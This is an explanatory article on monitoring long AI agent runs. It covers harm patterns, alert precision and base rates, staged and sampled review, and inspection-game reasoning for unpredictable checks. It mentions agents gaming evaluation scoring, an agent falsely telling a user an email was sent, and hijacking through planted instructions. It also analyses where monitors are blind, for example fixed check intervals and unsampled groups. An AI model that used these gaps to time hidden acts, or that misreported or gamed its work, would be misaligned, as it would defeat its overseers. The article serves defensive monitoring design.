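# Monitoring long AI agent runs that no human reads in full

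## What there is to watch, and the ways of watching it

An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal by taking actions through tools, such as running commands on a computer, editing files, sending requests to websites and writing emails. Monitoring an agent means examining that activity for signs that the agent is doing damage or has gone beyond what its task allows. When a chatbot answers one question at a time, a person can read the question and the answer. Agents now work for hours or days on a single task and take thousands of actions, so other AI models and fixed rules do most of the monitoring. How well these catch harmful actions is partly a question for AI research, but it also depends on probability, network security and how people behave when alarms keep going off. Incidents at AI companies in 2026 made the question urgent.

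### The agent loop, and how long it runs

Nearly all agents run on the same simple loop. The programming site indepth.dev describes a coding agent's loop in four steps. A program sends the model its context, meaning all the text the model has to work from at that moment. The model returns text, tool calls, or both. The program carries out the tool calls, adds the results to the context and sends it back. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call.

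The model usually writes a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, while working out what to do. An action is one tool call together with its result. A run, or trajectory, is the whole ordered record of reasoning, actions and results on one task. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) write a run as τ = (s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T, a_T, o_T) in *HINTBench*, a collection of 596 agent runs for testing safety auditors. Here s is the agent's state at each step, a is the action it takes, and o is what it observes in return. T, the number of steps, averages 24 in their collection but can be in the thousands in real work.

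How long a run lasts depends on whether one counts the time the agent spends waiting. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) follows an agent that keeps a manufacturer supplied with parts. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, and then waits three weeks for the goods. The agents in Anthropic's guide *Building always-on agents* (2026) also spend most of their time asleep. An event wakes the agent, and it does some work, saves information about what happened, and goes back to sleep. (Anthropic calls each waking stretch a "run", which is a narrower use of the word than the one here.) The saved information carries over, so a bad assumption the agent made on Monday can affect an action on Thursday that is recorded in a different transcript.

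A second way to measure the length of a run is by the difficulty of its task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports "time horizons", the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR's update of November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that the abilities of public models that bear on AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. It also notes that the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. Errors in such estimates affect the horizons more than their growth rate. *Robustness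 check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, a pseudonym, 2026) reworked METR's analysis and found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation.

A time horizon of a work week refers to how long the task would take a person, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes this distinction explicitly, noting that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions. This makes monitoring harder, because a task that would take an engineer a work week may be over in a day, which leaves only that day to step in.

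In practice, a reviewer works from a transcript. Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. PwC's *Context Window & Context Rot*, a guide for developers, gives a rule of thumb that a token is about three quarters of a word, which makes such a transcript roughly 375,000 words, or 1,250 pages. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take 25 hours, and a company with a hundred such runs a day would need more than 300 people doing nothing else. The estimate is rough, because the rule of thumb suits English prose and much of a transcript is code and program output, which people skim in some places and read slowly in others. But it would have to be wrong by a very large factor before people could feasibly read every run in full. Giving the whole transcript to an AI model does not solve the problem either, because models too miss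 more harmful actions as transcripts grow.

Prakash notes that businesses used to leave weeks-long tasks undone unless the return justified someone's time, and that agents make such work worthwhile because they need so little human attention. Reading every run in full would require that attention again. Long tasks are also getting cheaper faster than short ones. Anthropic reports that its Opus 5.5 model cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on one long coding benchmark, compared with 40% less on typical workloads. As long runs get cheaper, there will presumably be more of them.

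### Three shapes of harm

A harmful turn is the point or stretch in a run where the agent starts doing damage or leaves its permitted scope. These turns can look very different in the record, and a method that easily catches one kind may miss nearly all of another.

The easiest problem to recognize is a single conspicuous act. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to compare hotels and the agent books one. Anyone who saw that step next to the user's request would spot the problem, but the hard part is making sure a person or a program looks at it.

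Harm can also build up through a chain of steps that each look ordinary. Suppose an agent is repairing a company's reporting tool. It opens a settings file and finds the password to the customer database. It copies a table of customers to use as test data. Later it uploads its test folder to an outside service to share the results. Programmers routinely do each of these things, but in this order they send customer data out of the company. A monitor that judges each action separately is unlikely to flag any of them.

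Slow drift, or omission, leaves the least to see. For example, Prakash's stock-ordering agent might ask the manager to approve the price of its first dozen orders and then stop asking, as if the earlier approvals were a standing permission. Each later order looks just like the ones before it, so a reviewer can notice the missing request only by knowing it should be there.

None of the three requires an attacker. Wang and colleagues built HINTBench around runs in which the instructions are harmless, the tools work and nobody is feeding the agent false information. The agent can still do harm, for example by skipping the check on the recipient while rescheduling a meeting and sending private notes to the wrong person. They stress that such a failure can affect later decisions before anyone could notice it, so it may show up many steps after it began. Other researchers study agents that outsiders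 hijack, for instance by planting instructions in a document the agent will read. AI companies also have to consider a model that deliberately hides what it is doing. The cause matters for monitoring mainly because a deliberate act, unlike a mistake, may be timed for the point where monitoring is weakest.

### From record to response

Any monitoring system has five stages: recording, detection, triage, human decision and response. A weak stage limits every stage after it.

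Recording a run isn't entirely automatic. The software around a model may truncate old tool results or replace them with a summary to keep the context manageable, as indepth.dev explains. A monitor that sees only the agent's current context may therefore miss what happened three hours ago. Some systems keep a separate log for other purposes. In the "durable execution" that Prakash recommends, the system stores the result of every step that touches the outside world so that the agent can resume after a crash. This log is a useful record of actions, but it may not include the reasoning behind them, which isn't needed for crash recovery. The agent's own account can't replace a record of its actions or its reasoning. In one HINTBench failure, an agent's email tool returns an error, but the agent tells the user that the email was sent. Only a record containing both the tool's result and the agent's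 message would expose this.

A monitor is a model or rule that examines the agent's activity and raises an alert when it detects a problem. An alert is much more useful if it identifies where in the run the problem is. Wang and colleagues tested models on both detecting and locating problems, using F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 80 at telling risky runs from safe ones, but 36 when it had to find the risky steps and name the exact type of failure, even though the scoring accepted a location up to three steps off. Those runs averaged 24 steps. In a run of several thousand steps, an alert that doesn't locate the problem could leave the reviewer with most of the 25 hours of reading still to do.

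Triage means deciding which alerts deserve investigation, and in what order. Reviewers need it because they have an alert budget, the number of alerts they can investigate properly in a given time. Alerts beyond that number either wait or get only a glance.

Next, a person has to decide whether the alert is real. People sometimes disagree, even about short runs they have read in full. Three annotators for HINTBench independently accepted or rejected 1,147 candidate runs under shared written guidelines, and they disagreed on 29% of them. They were vetting constructed examples rather than investigating incidents, so the figure doesn't carry over directly, but it is a reason not to treat human review as infallible.

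Response is what people do after detection, such as stopping the run, cutting off the agent's access, and undoing the damage where possible. How much it can achieve depends on the detection delay, the time between the harmful turn and when someone able to act learns of it. A correct alert that arrives a week late may be good enough when an agent has been drifting for months, but it is useless when the agent has deleted a database.

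### The arrangements

A live monitor checks an action before or while the agent carries it out, and can stop it. This is the only arrangement that can reliably prevent an irreversible act. However, every check adds a wait, and every false alarm interrupts legitimate work. The monitor must also assess each action from the run so far, without seeing the agent's later actions. In the reporting-tool example, the settings file looks harmless until the upload.

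After-the-fact review, or offline monitoring, examines recorded activity. The reviewer, human or machine, can take its time and see how things turned out, which should help with chains and drift, but it cannot prevent what has already happened. Offline and live monitoring differ enough that results for one are weak evidence about the other. Wang and colleagues write that HINTBench tests auditing after the event, not whether a system could block or recover from a failure in a live run. Offline review can start a minute after each action, which makes it close to live monitoring, or at the end of the month, which makes it more like an accountant's audit.

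Staged review applies a quick check to everything, gives suspicious cases a more careful check, and sends what remains to people. METR does something like this when it measures time horizons. An evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, six for each task, and some agents cheat by gaming the scoring instead of doing the work. METR flags possible cheating with language models, with keyword searches and by hand, and several human reviewers then check the flagged runs. The whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, including time spent repairing broken tasks and infrastructure. Staged review lets a small number of experts cover many runs. Its weakness is the first stage, because the experts never see a case that the quick check judges harmless.

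Sampling means closely examining part of the activity, either whole runs or stretches within a run, chosen at random or by some rule. It suits harm that recurs, since repeated behavior will eventually appear in a random sample. It can also show what the first stage of a staged review has been missing. A small sample will usually miss a single bad act among thousands of actions.

Tripwires don't require reading any of the run. A tripwire is an alert tied to an event that should never occur in legitimate work, such as the use of a decoy password that no real task calls for. When one goes off, it is usually clear that something deserves a look. But the absence of an alert shows only that the agent didn't trigger the tripwire, and an agent that quietly stops asking for approval might never trigger one.

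Companies have only recently begun running agents for this long and in these numbers, so some of the best evidence about these monitoring arrangements comes from older fields. Hospital staff have long worked with machines that sound alarms all day. Analysts in security operations centres, who watch an organization's computers for attacks, get more alerts than they can investigate and have to choose among them. Network defenders look for intruders who log in with valid passwords and move from one computer to the next (lateral movement), which is about the closest parallel in any established field to a chain of ordinary-looking steps. These comparisons are limited, partly because intruders try to avoid detection and hospital patients do not.

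### Recall, false positives and precision

Three measures recur in nearly all of this evidence. Recall is the share of truly harmful cases that a monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of its alerts that are truly harmful cases. Here are invented results for a monitor that has examined 1,000 runs:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
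|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless runs | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All runs | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The monitor flagged 80 of the 100 harmful runs, so its recall is 80%. It flagged 45 of the 900 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 5%. Its precision is 64%, because 80 of its 125 alerts were right.

Recall matters to whoever would suffer the harm, while reviewers notice precision, because it determines how often an alert is worth opening. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of harmful cases among everything examined. As harm gets rarer, precision falls, even if the monitor is just as good as before. In the table, one run in ten is harmful. In HINTBench, 430 of 596 runs are harmful, or 72%, which is reasonable for a test but far higher than in a normal week of work.

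The meaning of any reported rate depends on whether it counts runs or individual actions. A false positive rate of 5% per run means one unnecessary alert for every twenty harmless runs. If the monitor judges each action separately and has the same rate per action, a single harmless run of 2,000 actions produces about a hundred unnecessary alerts.

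## The arithmetic of rare harm

The monitor in the table above had a precision of 64%, in a set where one run in ten was harmful. If only one run in a thousand were harmful, its precision would be less than 2%, even with the same recall and false positive rate. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the exact relation. Call the base rate b, the recall r and the false positive rate f. Harmful cases that raise an alert make up a share b × r of everything examined, and harmless cases that raise one make up (1 − b) × f. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

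precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

In the table, b × r is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and (1 − b) × f is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so precision is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. If b is 0.001 instead, the two products are 0.0008 and about 0.05, and precision falls to 1.6%.

The rule is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that an alert is true equal the odds of harm before the alert multiplied by r / f, the likelihood ratio. Here the ratio is 16, so an alert is fairly strong evidence, but if the odds of harm start at 1 to 999, an alert only raises them to 16 to 999.

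### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this rule to network security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) and a longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring how rare something is when judging what a positive test means. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is 99% accurate for both the sick and the healthy, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

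Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen workstations and about two dozen users. Each day its computers write about 1,000,000 audit records, which are log entries of what users and programs do. The site has perhaps two attempted intrusions a day, and each affects about ten records. So about 20 records in a million belong to intrusions, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. One security officer, who probably has other duties, deals with the alarms.

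If a detector catches every intrusive record and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a third of its alarms are still false. With a more realistic recall of 70%, precision is about 58%. If the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision drops to about 2%, even with perfect recall. Axelsson treats ten records as one event, so the higher rate produces about 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones.

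The false positive rate limits the odds that an alarm is true, because recall has little room to improve. Raising recall from 70% to 100% multiplies those odds by about 1.4, while cutting the false positive rate to a hundredth of its value multiplies them by 100. Axelsson compared published tests of detectors with the required false positive rate and found several detectors whose rates were ten to a thousand times too high.

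Axelsson acknowledged that the frequencies were assumptions. The result also depends on what counts as an event. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records while intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly.

### A day of 1,000 runs

Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000 runs a day of 20,000 actions each, and one of those runs contains ten harmful actions. The base rate is then ten in 20 million, 40 times lower than Axelsson's.

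A monitor that checks every action separately, with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, produces 9 true alerts and about 20,000 false ones a day. Roughly one alert in 2,200 is true. At two minutes per alert, reviewers would need about 670 hours to review one day's alerts.

Now suppose the monitor gives each run a single score and flags runs that score above a threshold. With 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, it produces about 20 false alerts a day and catches the harmful run on nine days out of ten. Precision is still only about 4%, but there are a thousand times fewer alerts.

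The saving in work may be much smaller than that. If the alerts don't show where the trouble is in each run, reviewers would have to read all 21 flagged runs in full, which would take more than 500 hours at the earlier estimate of 25 hours per run.

### How false alarms build up over a long run

The 2% rate is also a much harder standard than it looks. If a monitor checks n actions and each harmless one has a chance f of raising an alert, independently of the others, the chance that a harmless run raises at least one alert is

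1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| False positive rate per action | Harmless runs of 2,000 actions with an alert | Harmless runs of 20,000 actions with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 86% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 5 in 10,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

At Axelsson's rate of 1 false alert per 100,000 actions, about 18% of harmless 20,000-action runs raise an alert. Keeping that share to 1% requires a rate of about 5 in 10 million. A 2% rate per run works out to about one in a million per action, a thousand times stricter than the 0.1% assumed for the action-by-action monitor. So the drop from 20,000 false alerts to 20 comes from assuming a far better monitor, not from counting by run. A monitor that reads the whole run might do better, because the rest of the run may show that an odd-looking action is harmless. The tests discussed later examine whether real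 monitors do.

The formula assumes that false alarms are independent, but real ones probably cluster. A run in which an agent tests its own company's defenses might set off the monitor hundreds of times, while most other runs never do. With clustering, fewer than 18% of harmless runs would raise an alert, but the expected total number of false alerts would be the same.

Assuming independence can also make recall look too high. A monitor with a 20% chance of catching each harmful action has an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten if the chances are independent. But ten harmful actions in one run are likely to resemble each other, so a monitor that misses the first may well miss the rest.

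Measuring false alarms on whole runs avoids the assumption. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study a monitor that scores a model's output step by step and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a threshold. They count a safe sequence as a false alarm if any of its steps crosses the threshold, and they choose the threshold using complete, labelled sequences, so the measured rate already includes the effect of any clustering of false alarms within a run. Their method also corrects for small samples, so keeping the average false alarm rate to 1% requires at least 99 labelled examples, even if none of them raises an alarm.

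Schirmer and colleagues tested this on mathematical solutions and on conversations, which are much shorter than agent runs. Their guarantee also holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so a threshold set on runs of 2,000 actions could produce far too many false alarms once runs grow to 20,000.

### What a second stage adds

Suppose a more careful second monitor examines the 21 or so runs that the first one flags each day, and keeps 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 0.81 true alerts and about one false alert a day, so precision rises from 4% to about 45%. Overall recall falls from 90% to 81%.

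The first stage has a likelihood ratio of 90 / 2 = 45, and the second has a ratio of 90 / 5 = 18. Together they multiply the odds by 810, from 1:999 to 810:999. In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) derive the same rule for systems in which AI agents test software for weaknesses, and add that the benefit of the second stage disappears when the two stages' errors are correlated.

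Staging also saves money. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a security system that handles 422,509 events a day. Fast detectors reduce these to 4,732 signals, and the system merges related signals into 85 alerts a day for a language model to judge. Another 21 rare, severe signals skip the model. Analysts receive 42 to 47 alerts a day, of which two or three are false. The detectors take 11 millionths of a second per event, while the model adds 0.9 to 6.1 seconds per alert.

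The first stage of such a system can have a fairly low threshold for flagging. Anthropic screens conversations with its chatbot in two stages, and *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains that a false alarm at the first stage leads to a closer check instead of a refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the full system refuses 0.05% of production traffic and needs a fortieth of the computing power of the earlier version it was compared with. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a variation with two thresholds, in which a classifier that needs little computing power decides the clear cases and only the uncertain ones between the thresholds go to a language model.

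But a first stage that uses little compute may discard many real attacks along with the harmless traffic. In *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of models that screen web requests for attacks, the first stage was a set of rules that scored how unusual each request was and forwarded the top 20% to a language model. The model alone escalated 98% of a set of recent attacks, but the rules and model together escalated 73%. For attacks that bypass a login, the two together escalated only 29%, because the rules gave 80% of those attacks a score of zero, as they did most harmless traffic.

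### When both stages make the same mistakes

The 45% figure holds only if harmless runs that the first monitor flags are no more likely than other harmless runs to be flagged by the second. If the same unusual but legitimate behavior triggers both monitors, the second might keep half of the false alerts instead of 5%, and precision would fall to about 7%. If it kept all of them, it would not improve precision.

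Different methods can still make the same mistakes. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) had two quite different classifiers rate the severity of 82,332 records of network traffic. Each was wrong on a little under 20% of the records. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of the records, but both were wrong on 13.4%. The second classifier was wrong on about 69% of the records that the first got wrong. The two used the same features and training data, which McDonnell and colleagues think explains the overlap.

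Language models seem to have a similar problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven model families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Judging sentences isn't the same as monitoring agents, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found overlapping errors, especially among accurate models and models from the same developer. A company that uses one of its own models to check another's alerts should therefore expect less benefit from the second check than the formula predicts.

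Shared blind spots also matter when two monitors examine every run and an alert from either is enough to flag it. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, show that if the detectors are independent, their combined miss rate is the product of their separate miss rates. Two independent monitors that each miss 10% of harmful runs would together miss 1%. If they miss the same runs, they would still miss 10%, and their agreement would make those runs look safe.

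### Choosing a threshold from the alert budget

Most monitors produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to raise an alert. Companies can set that threshold to fit their alert budget, meaning the number of alerts their staff can review. The budget is much easier to establish than the base rate of harm, which companies generally don't know and would need in order to aim for a certain precision.

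Suppose the company's reviewers can properly investigate ten alerts a day. With 1,000 runs a day and very little harm, nearly all the alerts will be false, so the monitor can flag about 1% of harmless runs. The company scores a large sample of ordinary runs and sets the threshold so that 1% of them score above it. The best monitor is the one with the highest recall when its threshold is set this way. A few undetected harmful runs in the sample would barely move the threshold.

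If a second monitor removes 95% of the false alerts, the first can flag 20% of harmless runs and stay within the same budget. About 200 false alerts would go to the second monitor, and ten would reach people. The lower threshold should let the first monitor catch more harm, but it would require more computing.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, compare monitors this way, by the recall each achieves within a fixed false positive rate. They reject F1 scores because these depend on how common harm is in the test. For example, the whole-run monitor described above would have 99% precision in HINTBench, where 72% of runs are harmful, compared with 4% at the company.

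Some monitors have no usable threshold. Pramod and colleagues found that one of their designs gave the highest possible score to about a quarter of harmless conversations. Any threshold low enough to flag anything would flag that quarter too. At 1,000 runs a day, that means about 250 false alerts, far more than a budget of ten allows.

### When low precision is worth paying for

Axelsson's requirement doesn't include the cost of mistakes. Ulvila and Gaffney argue that detectors should be set to minimize expected cost, and should not be judged by their false alarm rates alone. If a miss costs C times as much as a false alarm, the expected cost per case is (1 − b) × f + C × b × (1 − r).

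They apply this to a 1998 US military test with 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 network sessions. At its strictest setting, one detector catches 60% of intrusions, and about 66% of its alarms are true. At its loosest, it catches 72%, but only about 24% of its alarms are true. If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the loosest setting is best, with an expected loss about 30% lower than the strictest.

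Medical researchers use the same reasoning in reverse. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, which implies he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By that logic, an alert with 4% precision is worth investigating if a miss is at least 22 times as bad as a false alert, while for the action-by-action monitor a miss would have to be about 2,200 times as bad.

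A monitor can also be less precise when acting on a false alarm does little harm. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) examines monitors that prompt a model to reconsider a step in its reasoning. In one case, more than 70% of the monitor's flags could be wrong and it would still improve the results. The required precision was 56% to 59% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that was more easily led into error when its reasoning had been correct. Having a second model check an agent's action before it goes ahead causes little disruption, but stopping a run that has been going for two days may cause a great deal.

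Whether a second stage is worthwhile can depend on what investigations cost and how much damage a harmful run does. Suppose investigating an alert costs $200. Having people investigate all 21 of the first stage's daily alerts costs about $3,800 a day more than investigating only those that survive the second stage, and it catches 0.09 more harmful runs a day. Each additional harmful run caught therefore costs about $42,000. The second stage is worth having if such a run typically does $5,000 of damage, but if one could destroy a customer database, the company may do better to pay people to investigate every first-stage alert.

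This is a good argument for a larger alert budget, but the existing reviewers would still work at the same speed. It also depends on reviewers investigating each alert equally well, however many are false. Axelsson believed that low precision would teach the security officer to ignore alarms, even when there were few enough to investigate. If reviewers wrongly dismissed half of the true alerts, the effective recall of the whole-run monitor would fall from 90% to 45%, and the review cost per harmful run caught would double.

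## How much can be left unread: sampling and accumulated evidence

The calculations so far are for a monitor that looks at everything. If the monitor only looks at a sample, how much a company can safely leave unread depends mostly on whether the harm recurs.

### Reading a random share of the runs

Suppose reviewers pick a share s of all runs at random, and recognize the harm in a harmful run with probability d. They catch a particular harmful run only if they both pick it and recognize the harm, which has probability s × d. If there are k harmful runs and the misses are independent, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − sd)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

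1 − (1 − sd)ᵏ

With s = 5% and d = 80%, this gives:

| Harmful runs | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 17 | 50% |
| 50 | 87% |
| 100 | 98% |

Random sampling is better at finding repeated problems than at catching a single harmful run. At the company with 1,000 runs a day, one of them harmful, reviewers who read 50 runs a day would take 25 days on average to find the first harmful one. That may be acceptable if an agent keeps skipping the same minor check. But if one run deletes the customer database, reviewers have only a 4% chance of finding it, and only after the deletion. Fifty long runs would also take about 1,250 hours to read, at the earlier estimate of 25 hours each, so an AI model would have to do most of the reading, and d would then be that model's recall.

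The formula overestimates the chance of detection if reviewers miss the same kind of harm every time. Suppose 80% recall means that they always recognize four kinds of harm out of five and never recognize the fifth. The chance of catching at least one of fifty runs with the same kind of harm then falls from 87% to 74%, and reading more runs cannot raise it above 80%.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses the same reasoning to plan audits in which staff at AI companies must explain AI-written work to independent auditors. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. The same chance takes 90 audits if 5% would fail, and about 4,600 if one in a thousand would. Bodkin and colleagues conclude that at low failure rates auditors need clues about where to look.

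A random sample with no harmful runs still gives an upper bound on how common they are likely to be. If a fraction p of all runs are harmful, the chance that n random runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n clean runs, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

If reviewers read 3,000 sampled runs and find no harm, the rate of harmful runs is probably below one in a thousand. At 1,000 runs a day, that limit still allows up to one harmful run a day, or 365 a year. If the reviewers recognize only 80% of harmful runs, the limit rises to one in 800, or about 450 a year. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million clean runs, which is about eight years of the company's runs. The limit applies only to the kind of runs in the sample, so a new model or a new set of permissions means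 starting the count again.

### Looking harder where harm is likelier

Reviewers are more likely to catch serious damage if they read a larger share of the runs that could cause it. They might weight the sample by the actions in a run (deleting files, paying money, sending data outside the company), by the permissions the agent holds, or by the score from a cheap monitor.

Say 50 of the 1,000 daily runs have access to customer data. Reviewers read 30 of those and 20 of the other 950. They have a 48% chance of catching a harmful run in the first group and a 1.7% chance in the second. If half of all harmful runs are in the first group, the average chance is about 25%, roughly six times higher than before for the same amount of reading. If access to customer data is unrelated to harm, the average chance is still 4%, so using a useless clue doesn't lower it.

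Weighted sampling skews the estimated rate of harm, but reviewers can correct for this by counting each run they read as the number of runs it represents. In this example, a run from the first group counts as 50/30, or about 1.7 runs, and one from the second as 950/20, or 47.5. Suppose reviewers find six harmful runs in the first group and one in the second over 30 days. The raw share is 7 out of 1,500, or 0.47%. The reweighted estimate is 57.5 out of 30,000, or 0.19%, not counting harm the reviewers failed to recognize. The single run from the second group contributes 47.5 of the 57.5, so the estimate is very uncertain.

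*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) measures this loss of precision in a simpler setting, where people check a sample of GPT-5.5's exam answers to estimate its overall accuracy. The researchers grouped the answers by the model's confidence and tried different ways of dividing the checks among the groups. Reweighting kept the estimates close to the truth on average in every case. But with 200 checks, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of checks and 2.46 when larger groups got more. A sample designed to catch harm in a small, risky group may therefore estimate the overall rate poorly.

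A cheap monitor's score can also mislead. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) shows that when a limited number of careful audits are used to correct such scores, more of the audits should go to the cases where the score is least reliable, which aren't necessarily those with the highest scores. If the monitor does badly on runs in an unusual programming language, for example, reviewers should read more of those runs, even when it rates them as harmless.

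### Why checks should be unpredictable

An agent that makes honest mistakes doesn't adapt to the sampling rule, but a model that deliberately hides harmful acts might, and so might an outsider who has hijacked an agent. Game theorists have studied this problem since the Cold War. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of events, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests.

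*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) explains the basic idea with ticket checks on public transport. Neither checking everyone nor checking nobody is stable, because everyone would pay in the first case, so the checks would waste money, and nobody would pay in the second. When inspectors check a share p of passengers and the fine is b, riding without a ticket costs p × b on average. Passengers are indifferent between paying and not paying when this equals the fare f, so the equilibrium is p = f/b. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, inspectors should check 5% of passengers.

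Munich's checks roughly followed this formula, but the inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because the checks weren't purely random, and habitual fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors in time. The formula doesn't carry over to AI models, because it is hard to say what would count as a fine for one, but the lesson that predictable checks are easier to evade still applies.

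von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, studies an inspector with m inspections to spread over n periods, facing someone who can count the inspections so far. If getting caught ends the game but brings no other penalty, the inspector should make every possible set of m periods equally likely. Once the inspections run out, the other side can break the rules freely. If the inspector commits to a random schedule in advance, the other side's best response is to behave for as long as any inspections remain.

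If reviewers use up a quota of 50 runs a day by mid-afternoon, they won't review any runs from later that day. Giving each run its own 5% chance of selection avoids this, but the workload will vary, usually between about 36 and 64 runs a day.

The same reasoning supports weighted sampling. Avenhaus notes that inspectors should put more effort where violations are more profitable, and that violations will concentrate there too. But every group of runs should have some chance of selection. A group that was never sampled would be a safe place to do harm, and reviewers couldn't estimate how much harm it contained, because reweighting can't correct for runs that nobody reads. Some of the sample should therefore always be random. Bodkin and colleagues also recommend this, mainly so that auditors can track trends.

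### Checking part of a run

Sampling within a run can save time too. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), a study of agents' unauthorized actions, each call to a language-model monitor took 33 seconds, longer than any of the three agents took per turn, and used at least four times as much computing. At that speed, checking 20,000 actions one after another would take more than seven days.

Suppose instead that the monitor checks once every 100 actions and recognizes 80% of the harm it reads. The result depends on how much each check covers:

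| Each check covers | Actions read over 20,000 | Chance of catching one isolated harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| The latest action alone | 200 | 0.8% |
| All actions since the last check | 20,000 | 80% |
| The whole history | about 2 million | at least 80% |

If the harm continues until someone stops it, all three methods take about 75 actions on average to detect it: 50 until the next check, and about 25 more because checks occasionally miss it. If the harm is a single act, checking only the latest action will almost certainly miss it, while the other two methods usually find it at the next check. Reading the whole history should be the best way to find chains of ordinary-looking steps, but it means rereading the early actions up to 200 times. The assumed 80% recall is also generous for this method, because models miss more as transcripts grow.

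Hiding the timing of checks can also shorten the delay before a violation is detected. Avenhaus analyzes a period with one check partway through and a thorough inspection at the end. If the inspected party can see when the check happens, the best time for it is halfway, and a violation can go undetected for half of the period. If they can't see it, the inspector should choose a random time in the first 63% of the period. If the check makes no errors, the formulas give an expected delay of 37% of the period. In a ten-hour run, that is 3.7 hours instead of five.

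Most language-model monitors for coding agents check at fixed intervals to save money. *Cadence* (2026) criticizes this because a healthy agent gets as much attention as a misbehaving one. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) describes a monitor that keeps a running estimate of the probability that something has changed, and skips observations while that probability is low. The probability rises during the gap, since a change could have happened unobserved, and eventually the monitor looks again. This detects changes much sooner than skipping the same share of observations at random. In one analysis in *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), the delay was within 10% of what full observation achieves, at less than half the observation cost. But the method relies on the change lasting. If the agent does one harmful thing during a gap and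 then returns to normal, later observations may show nothing wrong.

### Adding up weak signals

A monitor can also carry evidence forward from one action to the next without rereading everything. One way to do this is the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. Each action has a likelihood ratio, which is how much more common such an action is in harmful runs than in harmless ones. The test adds up the logarithms of these ratios and stops when the total crosses an upper limit, which flags the run, or a lower limit, which clears it.

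For a false positive rate of about 1% and a miss rate of about 10%, the upper limit is ln(0.90/0.01), or about 4.5, and the lower limit is ln(0.10/0.99), or about −2.3. Suppose that opening a file the task doesn't need is 1.5 times as common in harmful runs as in harmless ones. Each such action adds ln(1.5), or about 0.41, to the running total, so twelve in a row are enough to flag the run. Together they multiply the odds of harm by about 130. If only one run in a thousand is harmful, the odds that the flagged run is harmful are still only about 130 to 999, so it is probably harmless.

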